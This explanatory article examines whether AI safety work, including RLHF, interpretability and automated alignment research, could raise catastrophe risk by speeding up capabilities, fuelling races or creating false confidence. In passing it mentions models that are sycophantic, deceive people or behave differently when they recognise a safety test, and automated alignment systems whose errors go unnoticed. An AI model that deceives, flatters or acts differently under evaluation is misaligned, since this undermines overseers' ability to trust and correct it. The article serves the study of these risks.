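# AI safety measures that may raise the risk of catastrophe

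## What it means for a safety measure to raise risk

A measure meant to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) can instead raise it. The best-known dispute over such a measure concerns preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. The researcher Paul Christiano worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 as a contribution to safety, and still supported that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). A critic replied in the comments that RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

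A measure has negative efficacy when the probability of catastrophe is higher with it than without it:

P(catastrophe with the measure) − P(catastrophe without it) > 0

Suppose the risk of catastrophe without a safety measure is 10%. The measure's benefits alone would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, and its harms alone would raise it. These are its gross effects, and its net effect is the difference between them. If the harms add 0.4 points, the risk falls to 9.4% and the measure has worked. If they add 1.5 points, the risk rises to 10.5% and the measure has negative efficacy. The benefits are the same size in both cases, so knowing them isn't enough to tell whether the measure raises or lowers risk.

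### Catastrophe, capabilities and alignment

Writers on AI risk use very different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, sets a fairly low threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, an AI model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) addresses existential risks, which it defines as risks that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Most people who worry about safety measures backfiring mean something close to this second definition, such as human extinction or a permanent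 loss of control to AI systems.

The definition of negative efficacy works with either threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, provided that both probabilities use the same threshold. A measure could lower the risk of small catastrophes and raise the risk of large ones, for instance if it prevented minor incidents that would have served as warnings.

Under the Californian law, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also have combined annual revenue of more than $500 million. People also use "frontier developer" more loosely to mean the companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

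Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not its makers or users want it done. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "alignment research" to mean work aimed at making AI systems themselves less hazardous by addressing tendencies such as dishonesty, power-seeking and harmful goals. They treat it as one branch of safety research, alongside work on robustness, monitoring and the institutions around AI.

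Safety and capabilities are hard to separate. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of a more capable language model, which is better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that a researcher might therefore improve a model's safety score either without changing its general capabilities or by making it more capable overall. The second method can produce an equally good score, but its effect on total risk is much less clear because the extra capability can help or harm.

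### What negative efficacy is not

A measure that does nothing leaves the risk at 10%. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes one way such measures arise, in which developers present a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety by reporting safety scores that rise with capabilities anyway. Ineffective work may be very common. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, thought it overwhelmingly likely that almost any given piece of work on alignment, security or the inner workings of models would not matter in the end. That is disappointing, and perhaps a reason to spend the money elsewhere, but it is not evidence that the work raised the risk.

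A measure can also lower the risk and still cost more than it is worth. Take the version of the example in which the risk falls from 10% to 9.4%. Someone who puts the loss from a catastrophe at $10 trillion should pay up to $60 billion for that 0.6-point reduction. On that valuation, a measure costing $100 billion is a bad purchase, even though it makes catastrophe less likely. The distinction matters in policy debates, where "this rule will do more harm than good" can mean that the rule is expensive or that it is dangerous. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the other.

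The same version of the example shows that harmful side effects do not prove negative efficacy either. The measure does add 0.4 points of risk, but a critic who documents this has established only a gross effect. To show negative efficacy, the critic must also estimate the benefit. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they describe a measure's benefits and leave out its harmful side effects.

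A measure can also raise risk through bad luck. Suppose that before anyone adopts the measure, the best evidence gives a 90% chance that its harm will be 0.4 points, for a net fall in risk of 0.6 points, and a 10% chance that its harm will be 1.5 points, for a net rise of 0.5 points. The expected change is 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × (+0.5), or a fall of 0.49 points. Adopting the measure is therefore a good bet for reducing risk, even though it has a one in ten chance of backfiring, or raising the risk on balance. If it does backfire, the people who chose it may still have reasoned well. A catastrophe would not by itself show that the measure had backfired, because even at a risk of 9.4%, catastrophe follows about once in eleven times.

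### What would have happened otherwise

The 10% is the risk in a world without the measure, so nobody can observe it. Other people would also behave differently in that world. For example, a competitor might have built the same thing six months later. Comparing the risk before and after the measure is not a substitute, because the risk may rise for years as models grow more capable, even while the measure keeps it lower than it would have been.

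One commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work on preference training made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they would not have, because it sped up capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently does make a difference, and he thought this was the main kind of effect that anything has in most of science and engineering. He also replied that a harm that would not otherwise have happened still has to be compared in size with the benefits. In other words, the commenter had treated a gross effect as a net one. Both replies seem right, but they leave the sizes of the effects open, and the first applies equally to harms, so starting a commercial race earlier would count against the work.

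A measure that appears to raise risk may lower it once we account for what other companies would have done anyway, but only if they would have caused a larger share of its harm than of its benefit. Suppose a measure appears to add 1.5 points of risk and remove 1 point. If other companies would have caused two-thirds of the added risk anyway, the measure is responsible for only 0.5 points of it and lowers risk by 0.5 points on balance. But if they would also have supplied two-thirds of the benefit, the measure is responsible for removing only about 0.33 points and still raises risk by about 0.17 points.

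Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that AI progress would slow only slightly if everyone who regards AI as very dangerous stayed away from AI companies. The remaining companies, he argued, would take up the investment and much of the talent. He would like slower progress, other things being equal, but still thinks their absence would be bad on net. His estimate is a judgement unsupported by measurement, and he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, who co-founded it.

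Whether a measure raises risk depends partly on what the same people would have done without it. Karnofsky imagines an alignment technique that excites researchers so much that they drop a rival approach. The technique fails, but the rival would have worked. If the rival would have cut the risk from 10% to 9%, the technique has negative efficacy even though it does nothing by itself, because the risk stays at 10%.

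### A higher risk or an earlier one

Some measures change when a risk arrives. Suppose safety work brings powerful AI forward by a month and alters nothing else. The probability of a catastrophe before a fixed date, say the end of 2035, rises because more of the dangerous period now falls before that date, but the probability of a catastrophe at any time stays at 10%. People who disagree about whether the work "raised the risk" may have different periods in mind. Negative efficacy is clearest as a claim about the whole period, and a change of date counts towards it only if it changes the probability that a catastrophe ever happens.

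The timing of deployment can make a difference because preparation takes time. *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on backfire, reproduces a passage in which Wei Dai argues that solving the safety problems company leaders can easily see will bring deployment forward, leaving less time for the problems they cannot see.

The size of such an effect depends on how much risk each lost week of preparation adds. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, but added that he had not thought about it much. If, purely for illustration, each year of preparation lowers the risk by half a percentage point, losing four weeks adds about 0.04 points, and losing almost ten months adds 0.4. If the last year before powerful AI lowers the risk by far more than half a point, losing the same amount of time adds far more risk.

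A later date can be worse as well. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher and will not stop her falling. Giving it to her is a mistake, since she will fall from a greater height. Their argument about AI has the same premises:

- a safety failure will happen at some point;
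- the more powerful AI is at the first failure, the worse one should expect things to be;
- safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to have reached by then;
- one should not do what one expects to make things worse.

A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If such an event is certain, no measure can change its probability, so no measure has negative efficacy at that threshold. The measure does change how severe the first failure is. By delaying that failure, it makes it more likely to meet a higher threshold, such as human extinction, and so has negative efficacy at the higher threshold.

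The argument depends heavily on its first premise. If a measure has a fair chance of preventing the failure altogether, that chance counts in the measure's favour. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough for this, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people and because near-perfect reliability becomes ever harder to achieve. Even if they are right, one could reject the second premise by limiting the damage that a failure does, or object that the argument shouldn't focus on the first failure if people learn from it. The argument describes a real possibility for measures that postpone trouble without preventing it, but it applies much less to measures that contain it.

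### Routes by which safety work could raise the risk

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) lists eight mechanisms that Schmied takes seriously. He estimates a 60% chance or so that AI safety has been net positive so far, but says he holds that figure loosely.

He opens with a remark by Karnofsky. Wiblin had asked whether someone could be 60% confident that a project helps, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky replied, and added that he had to live with the possibility that his own impact would be negative. Karnofsky was talking about effects on the future over billions of years, and he largely accepted that 60/40 was more reasonable for narrower goals. Some of his doubts also concerned whether control by AI systems would be a bad outcome at all. His figure is therefore not an estimate of how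 often safety measures make catastrophe more likely.

One of Schmied's entries, that future AI systems may have moral standing, mainly concerns how valuable it is to prevent extinction rather than whether a measure makes extinction more likely. Most of the other entries fall under six routes.

| Route | How the risk rises | Entries in Schmied's list |
|---|---|---|
| Faster capabilities | Safety work produces methods that also make systems more capable | Technical spillovers from preference training, research on models' inner workings, and capability tests |
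| More money | Safety work draws funding, talent and attention to AI | Spillovers through funding, recruitment and publicity |
| More racing | Safety concerns lead people to start competing projects, or set states against each other | The part that safety activity played in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic; conflict between great powers |
| Riskier decisions | People believe that a system is safer than it is and go ahead | Safetywashing and a false sense of security |
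| Direct harm | The measure itself creates a danger | Attempts at control that turn AI systems against people; better odds for a human takeover |
| Displacement | A rule or a slowdown moves development to less careful developers | Bad regulation, in part |

Displacement has the weakest support in the list. Schmied deliberately left out the worry that safety work slows the more careful developers, on the grounds that Anthropic had taken the lead and that fear of China overtaking the United States had eased. Those are reasons to think careful developers can keep up, but they do not show what happens when a law covers only some developers.

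A few entries are hard to classify. Schmied worries that activism will polarise people against the cause, and that growth and professionalisation will erode the field's integrity. Either would do its damage mostly by weakening other safety measures. The entry on human takeover is hard to classify because confining powerful AI to a few projects may make it less likely that people lose control of it but more likely that a small group uses it to seize power. Anyone who counts both as catastrophes has to add the two probabilities, allowing for any overlap, before saying whether the measure raises or lowers the total risk.

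The routes also overlap. Investment raises risk largely because it speeds up capabilities, and a race raises risk partly because it attracts investment. If a critic blames preference training for 0.4 points of risk through the investment that ChatGPT attracted, and for another 0.4 points through the capabilities which that investment funded, the critic has counted the same harm twice.

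## Does safety research speed up AI capabilities?

Safety researchers study the same models as the people who make those models more capable, often with the same tools, so one group's discoveries can be useful to the other. A capability externality is progress in AI capabilities that is a by-product of safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to keep these externalities as small as they can, and AI Safety Book recommends differential technological development, which means speeding up safety technology while slowing down more dangerous technology. Some critics go further and argue that a good deal of safety research has made catastrophe more likely. Their argument has four premises:

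- safety research produces methods or insights that improve capabilities;
- these improvements arrive earlier than they would have without it;
- their earlier arrival raises the probability of catastrophe;
- this rise is larger than the fall that the research achieves by making systems safer.

Few people in the debate deny that some safety work improves capabilities. The disagreement is mostly about how much sooner that work brings the improvements and how much the lost time matters.

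### Interpretability and new architectures

Preference training is the best-known safety method that also made models more useful. A smaller example comes from interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, where it is easier to trace how a safety paper led to a new model design.

Most large language models are Transformers. They rely on attention, an operation that compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, studied induction heads, which are parts of the attention system that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head makes "Lovelace" a more likely continuation. The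 paper presented preliminary evidence that induction heads account for most of a Transformer's ability to pick up patterns from the text it is given. Olsson and colleagues saw such reverse-engineering as one possible way to address safety problems.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), a group based mainly at Stanford, used the finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve state space models, an alternative to attention. These models keep a running memory of the text, and the compute they need grows only a little faster than the text's length. They needed less compute than attention on long texts but were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two artificial tasks that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. In the induction task, a model must repeat the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. Two existing state space designs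 got 35.6% and 6.8% right, compared with 100% for attention and 5% for guessing. In associative recall, where a model must look up the value paired with a given key, they scored 86% and 78%, compared with 100% for attention.

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs were poor at remembering a token that appears after a particular event and at comparing tokens far apart. They built a new layer, H3, to do both, and it scored 100% and 99.8% on tests of the two abilities. H3 also had lower perplexity on ordinary text, which means it was better at predicting the next token. At about 125 million parameters, the two older designs had perplexities of 24.9 and 24.0, compared with 21.0 for H3 and 20.6 for a Transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers did better than the Transformer, at 19.6. However, a hybrid of one of the older designs and two attention layers reached 19.8, so most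 of the improvement over the Transformer didn't depend on H3.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended the approach in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They used recall and induction tasks from interpretability research to work out which properties of attention mattered, then designed an operation that had the same properties but needed less computation. At 335 million parameters, their model matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation. In a passage quoted in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, they wrote that their work "would not have been possible without" several things, including research on the inner workings of Transformers.

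These papers are good evidence that interpretability findings can help people design models. It is much less clear how long the designers would have taken without those findings. *Zoology* (2023) notes that associative recall had a long history before interpretability researchers took it up. Somebody could therefore have used it to diagnose the same weakness without their work.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concludes that the two papers probably won't bring powerful AI much closer, because architectures like theirs seem unlikely to become the best available, but that the risk of publishing such research deserves more attention than it had received. One commenter knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. That is weak evidence of safety, since companies often keep the designs of their best models secret and the comment came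 soon after the papers. Another commenter thought the field harmful on balance, because more and better papers used interpretability to improve capabilities than used it for alignment. He suggested that researchers study models' values specifically and publish only what bears on alignment. A third commenter pointed out that such narrow research is less likely to help with problems that nobody yet knows about.

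### Safety scores that rise with capability

In 2024, *Safetywashing* tested how often safety scores rise with capabilities. The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each model's capabilities score was its value on the first principal component, the weighted combination of test results that varied most between models. This component accounted for about 71% of the variation.

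The researchers next compared the ranking of models by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model.

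| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, judged to match human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
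| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoidance of stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoidance of bias where the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The correlation between a safety property and capabilities can depend heavily on how the property is measured. One example is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Among chat models, calibration had a 20% correlation with accuracy when measured by one standard formula, calibration error, and a 95.5% correlation when measured by another, the Brier score. The second correlation is higher because the Brier score also rewards being right more often.

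Given these correlations, a better TruthfulQA score may only reflect a more capable model. The correlations don't show that work on truthfulness made the models more capable, because the sample ran from models with half a billion parameters to ones with more than a hundred billion, and much of the pattern could come from size alone. By contrast, the more capable models were more sycophantic, so a reduction in sycophancy can't come simply from making a model more capable.

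A more direct test is to train a single model and compare its capabilities before and after. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) came close to this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They searched for training methods to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy and deception, and rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten failures, they found methods that made the model safer on a benchmark not used in the search. Safety scores can therefore improve without much loss of capability. But they checked only for losses. A method that made the model better at mathematics as well as less deceptive would have passed, so the experiment does not show whether, or how much, the safety methods improved capabilities.

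### Whether the improvement would have come anyway

Christiano defended his work partly by arguing that others would soon have done the same. In a published reply, researchers at Conjecture, an alignment company, argued that discoveries that look obvious afterwards can go unmade for years, because few people work at the forefront of machine learning and they faced little commercial pressure before ChatGPT.

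The Conjecture researchers gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to reason in steps before it answers. They said a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the trick a few years before it became widely known. Once it was widely known, companies started training models to reason this way. Christiano replied that the trick spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, that people at AI companies had discussed it many times, and that the delay had almost no effect on the pace of progress. He also doubted that training models to use it had added much.

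He was too dismissive on that last point, because the technique later led to reasoning models, which were a major advance. But his main point may still be right, since a trick that anyone would try on a mathematics problem is unlikely to stay undiscovered for long once models are good enough to use it.

Some safety projects probably shorten the time to powerful AI much more than others. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *A note about differential technological development* that mainstream research is more likely to produce something useful for capabilities, but also more likely to produce something that others would have found a few months later. Stranger research rarely shortens the time to powerful AI, but could shorten it by much more when it does. He advises both kinds of researcher to be careful about publishing.

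### How far an early gain moves the deadline

The Conjecture researchers also argued that a small gain in AI capabilities today makes a big difference later, because progress often looks exponential for a while. They argued that such a gain might bring the first lethal AI system much closer.

If capabilities grow exponentially, a discovery that raises them by a fixed percentage adds more and more to their level over time, but it brings forward the date they reach any given level by a constant amount. Suppose capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 10%. They will be 10% higher at every later time and will reach any given level about 50 days sooner, because that is how long they take to grow by 10%. The gain is 50 days whether the discovery comes ten years before the dangerous level or one year before. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the "slight" increase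 in the Conjecture researchers' graph equalled all the progress the whole field would make in a third to a half of the time remaining.

Early gains matter more if progress feeds on itself so strongly that growth is faster than exponential. In hyperbolic growth, capabilities are inversely proportional to the time left before they become infinite. A 10% gain with ten years left brings that date forward by about 11 months, while the same gain with one year left brings it forward by about a month. AI systems that improve AI research might produce this kind of growth. However, the Conjecture researchers did not argue for such growth, and their exponential model does not support the claim that early gains have a growing effect on the deadline.

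They also warned that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own small acceleration of capabilities as harmless, the accelerations would add up. This is correct, and a good reason to consider the whole field's combined effect, as Christiano does in the model below.

### The overhang argument

Making an advance sooner might leave more time later. Holding back an easy improvement creates an overhang, which is capability that existing models and hardware would allow but that nobody has yet put to use. Models keep growing in the meantime, and someone may later add the improvement to a much more powerful system. Christiano argues that faster progress now therefore tends to mean slower progress afterwards.

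He gives the example of a change that makes AI look a year more advanced today. He thinks it plausible that this would bring powerful AI only half a year closer, because investment, producing chips, training researchers and building products all take time. The world would then lose a year of preparation now and regain half a year later. If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the net effect is −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. If it is worth three times as much, the world gains the equivalent of half a present year. But if the world regains only a fifth of a year, later years have to be worth five times as much for it to break even.

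Christiano thinks later years are more valuable because researchers will have dangerous behaviour to study and more people will take the risk seriously. Even so, he does not think the overhang argument justifies speeding up AI. He guessed that faster progress went from good to bad on balance around the time of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He thinks the overhang cancels part of that harm. He also thought it fairly likely that he would change his mind, if it turned out that really useful safety work had not begun until later.

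The Conjecture researchers objected that drawing out an overhang amounts to advancing capabilities, and that nobody knows which capabilities are safe to draw out. Christiano can accept the first part, since he claims that advances have effects in both directions. His claim that the world gets half a year back is harder to defend. One commenter imagined a case where closing an overhang was the only step left before human-level AI. Closing it would then bring the danger forward without regaining any time. The world also regains less time if impressive results attract investment that would otherwise have come later. The argument works best for improvements that someone is almost certain to make anyway and that don't excite investors much.

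### Serial and parallel research

Soares thinks losing time does far more harm than Christiano believes, because some alignment research cannot be hurried. He offers a toy example in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work, because the 25-year pieces can no longer be finished in time.

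Soares counts observing how models behave as parallel work, since thousands of people can do it at once. Serial work includes finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He compares it to general relativity, which he thinks needed someone to spend years rebuilding the basic ideas, and to fields in which a new generation had to grow up with a flawed framework before anyone could replace it. He rejects the defence that a project produces two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress. He says that the alignment progress is usually parallel, and that the field is not limited by parallel work.

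The example makes the harm from delay look more certain than it is. Losing two years is fatal only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years, losing two years would lower the chance of finishing the serial work in time by 4 percentage points. That is still a large harm, but the example also requires the parallel work, and a project that finished that work in time could do more good than this harm.

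Other objections were factual. One commenter noted that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineering speeds up greatly when more people work on it, as it did in wartime. Soares's side replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to solve it. Christiano disagreed with the distinction between serial alignment work and parallel capabilities work, and said that Soares had given no real evidence for it.

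Capabilities research may have serial parts too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one team would, so extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks. If some steps in building AGI also take a fixed time, safety work that helps with the other steps doesn't bring AGI forward. Soares's argument holds only if alignment has more serial work left than capabilities research does. That seems plausible if AGI mostly requires making current systems larger, but doubtful if it requires new ideas.

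### Christiano's model

The disagreements so far are partly about numbers, and Christiano proposed a simple way to combine them:

harm from capability externalities ÷ benefit of safety research ≈ A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety. He used 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research. B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore the issue, as a fraction of how much they would by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. He used 10. C is greater than 1 because bringing AI forward by a month also takes a month away from every other useful kind of preparation.

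If A is at its upper value of 10%, then in a month safety researchers produce a month of safety progress and speed up capabilities by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 months, or about seven hours. Multiplying by 10 gives a harm equal to 0.1 months of safety progress, which cancels 10% of the benefit. If A is 1%, the harm cancels 1%. The net effect is negative when A × B × C is greater than 1.

| B, with C = 10 | A = 1% | A = 10% |
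|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Christiano's guess) | harm is 1% of the benefit | harm is 10% of the benefit |
| 1 | 10% | 100%, the break-even point |
| 10 | 100%, the break-even point | 1,000% |

Christiano thought the main disagreement was over B. He said many people in AI safety put it at about 1, and at more like 10 for the best alignment work. One argument for a high figure is that safety researchers might have unusually valuable ideas because they try to understand models rather than just enlarge them. Christiano replied that people in machine learning have consistently overrated clever ideas compared with spending more money on larger models, and that most of the safety community's ideas are irrelevant to progress. He thought it more plausible that safety-minded people had accelerated AI when they set out to build more capable systems, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The H3 and Hyena papers fit his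 view better than the opposing one, but two papers are too few to establish the value of B for a whole field.

He also thought the model exaggerates the harm, because it treats safety research as only a tenth of everything that reduces risk but capabilities research as everything that brings powerful AI closer. He put the share of capabilities research below 30%, since better chips, experience with products and a growing workforce also matter. Multiplying the original range by 0.3 gives 0.3% to 3%, and his own estimate was about 1%.

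Avoiding whole topics would then do far more harm than good. Christiano guessed that giving up 30% of possible safety topics would be at least two to four times worse than scaling down all safety work by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics and get in one another's way. He compared a project that yields one unit of safety and no capabilities with one that yields ten units of safety and one of capabilities, where each unit takes a similar amount of labour. At the upper value of A, a unit of capabilities is about as bad in the model as a unit of safety is good (A × C = 1), so the first project has a net value of one unit and the second a net value of nine.

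The weakest part of the model is its denominator, which rests on the assumption that a month of safety research is worth a month of safety progress. If the research delivers only a tenth of what its supporters believe, the harm in the upper case rises from 10% of the benefit to 100%. Even a small speedup in capabilities is therefore enough to make ineffective research harmful. Soares's view also implies a smaller benefit, since he thinks most alignment work speeds up something that isn't the bottleneck. Christiano remarked that people who call safety work harmful usually also think it doesn't help, and that the second claim is the more important one for them.

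C may also have changed. Christiano expected it to rise as the world began to adapt to AI, because each lost month would then take away more preparation. If C were 100, his upper estimate would be at the break-even point before his corrections, and at about 30% after them.

An average for the whole field is a poor guide to a particular project, and the people best placed to estimate a project's B are often those who want to carry it out. The Conjecture researchers stressed that capabilities work brings money and prestige, and that any group can publish an advance without asking anyone else. They wanted an overwhelming case before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of alignment. A researcher who had worked at DeepMind replied that he had not felt those incentives there. Still, these concerns give some support to Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice as a rule of thumb. Christiano's numbers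 imply that researchers should check projects that look unusually useful for capabilities, and otherwise choose whatever helps safety most.

### AI systems that do alignment research

Chen and colleagues' experiment raises the question in a new form because they had AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, search for the training methods. Each agent reads the literature, proposes a method, trains a small model for about half an hour on a single processor, sends the result to a separate evaluator and tries again. Five agents work on each failure for up to 48 hours and share their results.

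For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method did better than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The comparison favours the agents, since the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

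Very little in this procedure is specific to safety. Anyone who replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of programming or mathematics would have a system for automating capabilities research. Chen and colleagues published their code, and some of their findings would apply directly to such a system. For example, in single trials on sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they could not. Surveying the literature beforehand helped by a similar amount.

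This does not mean that B is high for such work. Capabilities researchers have plenty of benchmarks and strong commercial reasons to automate their own jobs, so they would probably build these systems without an example from alignment research. Automation could still leave safety further behind. Chen and colleagues worry that the harder alignment failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities even if alignment research did not help capabilities.

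Some alignment research has no reliable score to optimise. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that many important tasks in the field are hard to supervise, so AI systems doing this research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Those errors would make people falsely confident that the next system is aligned. In Christiano's model, the research would then be less beneficial than it appears, while the same tools could also advance capabilities.

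One proposed remedy is to improve the abilities that alignment research needs most. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny want AI systems to be able to fully automate safety work before they become more dangerous. They accept that some general acceleration of AI capabilities might be unavoidable. Other researchers have suggested improving AI systems' reasoning on philosophical and conceptual questions, where nobody can look up the right answer.

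Training AI systems to reason better about alignment could also speed up capabilities, because ordinary AI research needs much the same abilities. It too involves vague questions and sparse feedback, and gains in one kind of reasoning can spread to others, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. Supporters sometimes answer that companies already spend so much on capabilities that a small safety project won't add anything. But they also say that companies have neglected these abilities and that progress on them would be easy. If so, and if capabilities research needs similar abilities, a small project could speed up capabilities for the same reason that it could help alignment. Better reasoning would also not be enough to hand alignment research over to AI systems, because people would have to trust the systems to use it honestly. Critics of the proposal therefore prefer to work on trustworthiness,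 for example by stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a safety test. They expect this work to do less for capabilities.

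## Did preference training make language models commercially viable?

If any safety project sped up AI far more than Christiano's average, it was most likely preference training. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and within three months Google and Microsoft were competing to release their own chatbots.

### How RLHF works

A language model such as GPT-3 learns to predict the next token in text from the internet, so it continues a prompt with likely text, which may not be what the user wants. For example, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old (Fortune, 2022).

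In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to make GPT-3 better at following instructions. They trained the resulting model, InstructGPT, in three steps.

First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.

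Next came comparisons. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs of answers. The researchers used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. If y₁ is the answer that the contractor preferred and y₂ is the other one, the loss for that pair is

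loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the reward model scores the contractor's preferred answer one point higher than the other, it gives that choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss, so the scores come to predict people's choices.

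The last step was reinforcement learning. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. No person had to rate these answers, which kept the method affordable. However, a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people have compared, and the language model may stumble on strange answers that score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had after the first step:

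R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 points.

The penalty does not correct the raters' biases. OpenAI (2022) admitted when it launched ChatGPT that the chatbot was often long-winded, partly because trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

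The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, the model it was built on.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Preference training began outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to reward with a formula, from about an hour of this feedback. They presented the method partly as a response to worries that AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from people's values.

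In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied preference training to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They used 5,000 comparisons to teach it to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style, and people preferred the results to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the text, perhaps because some raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

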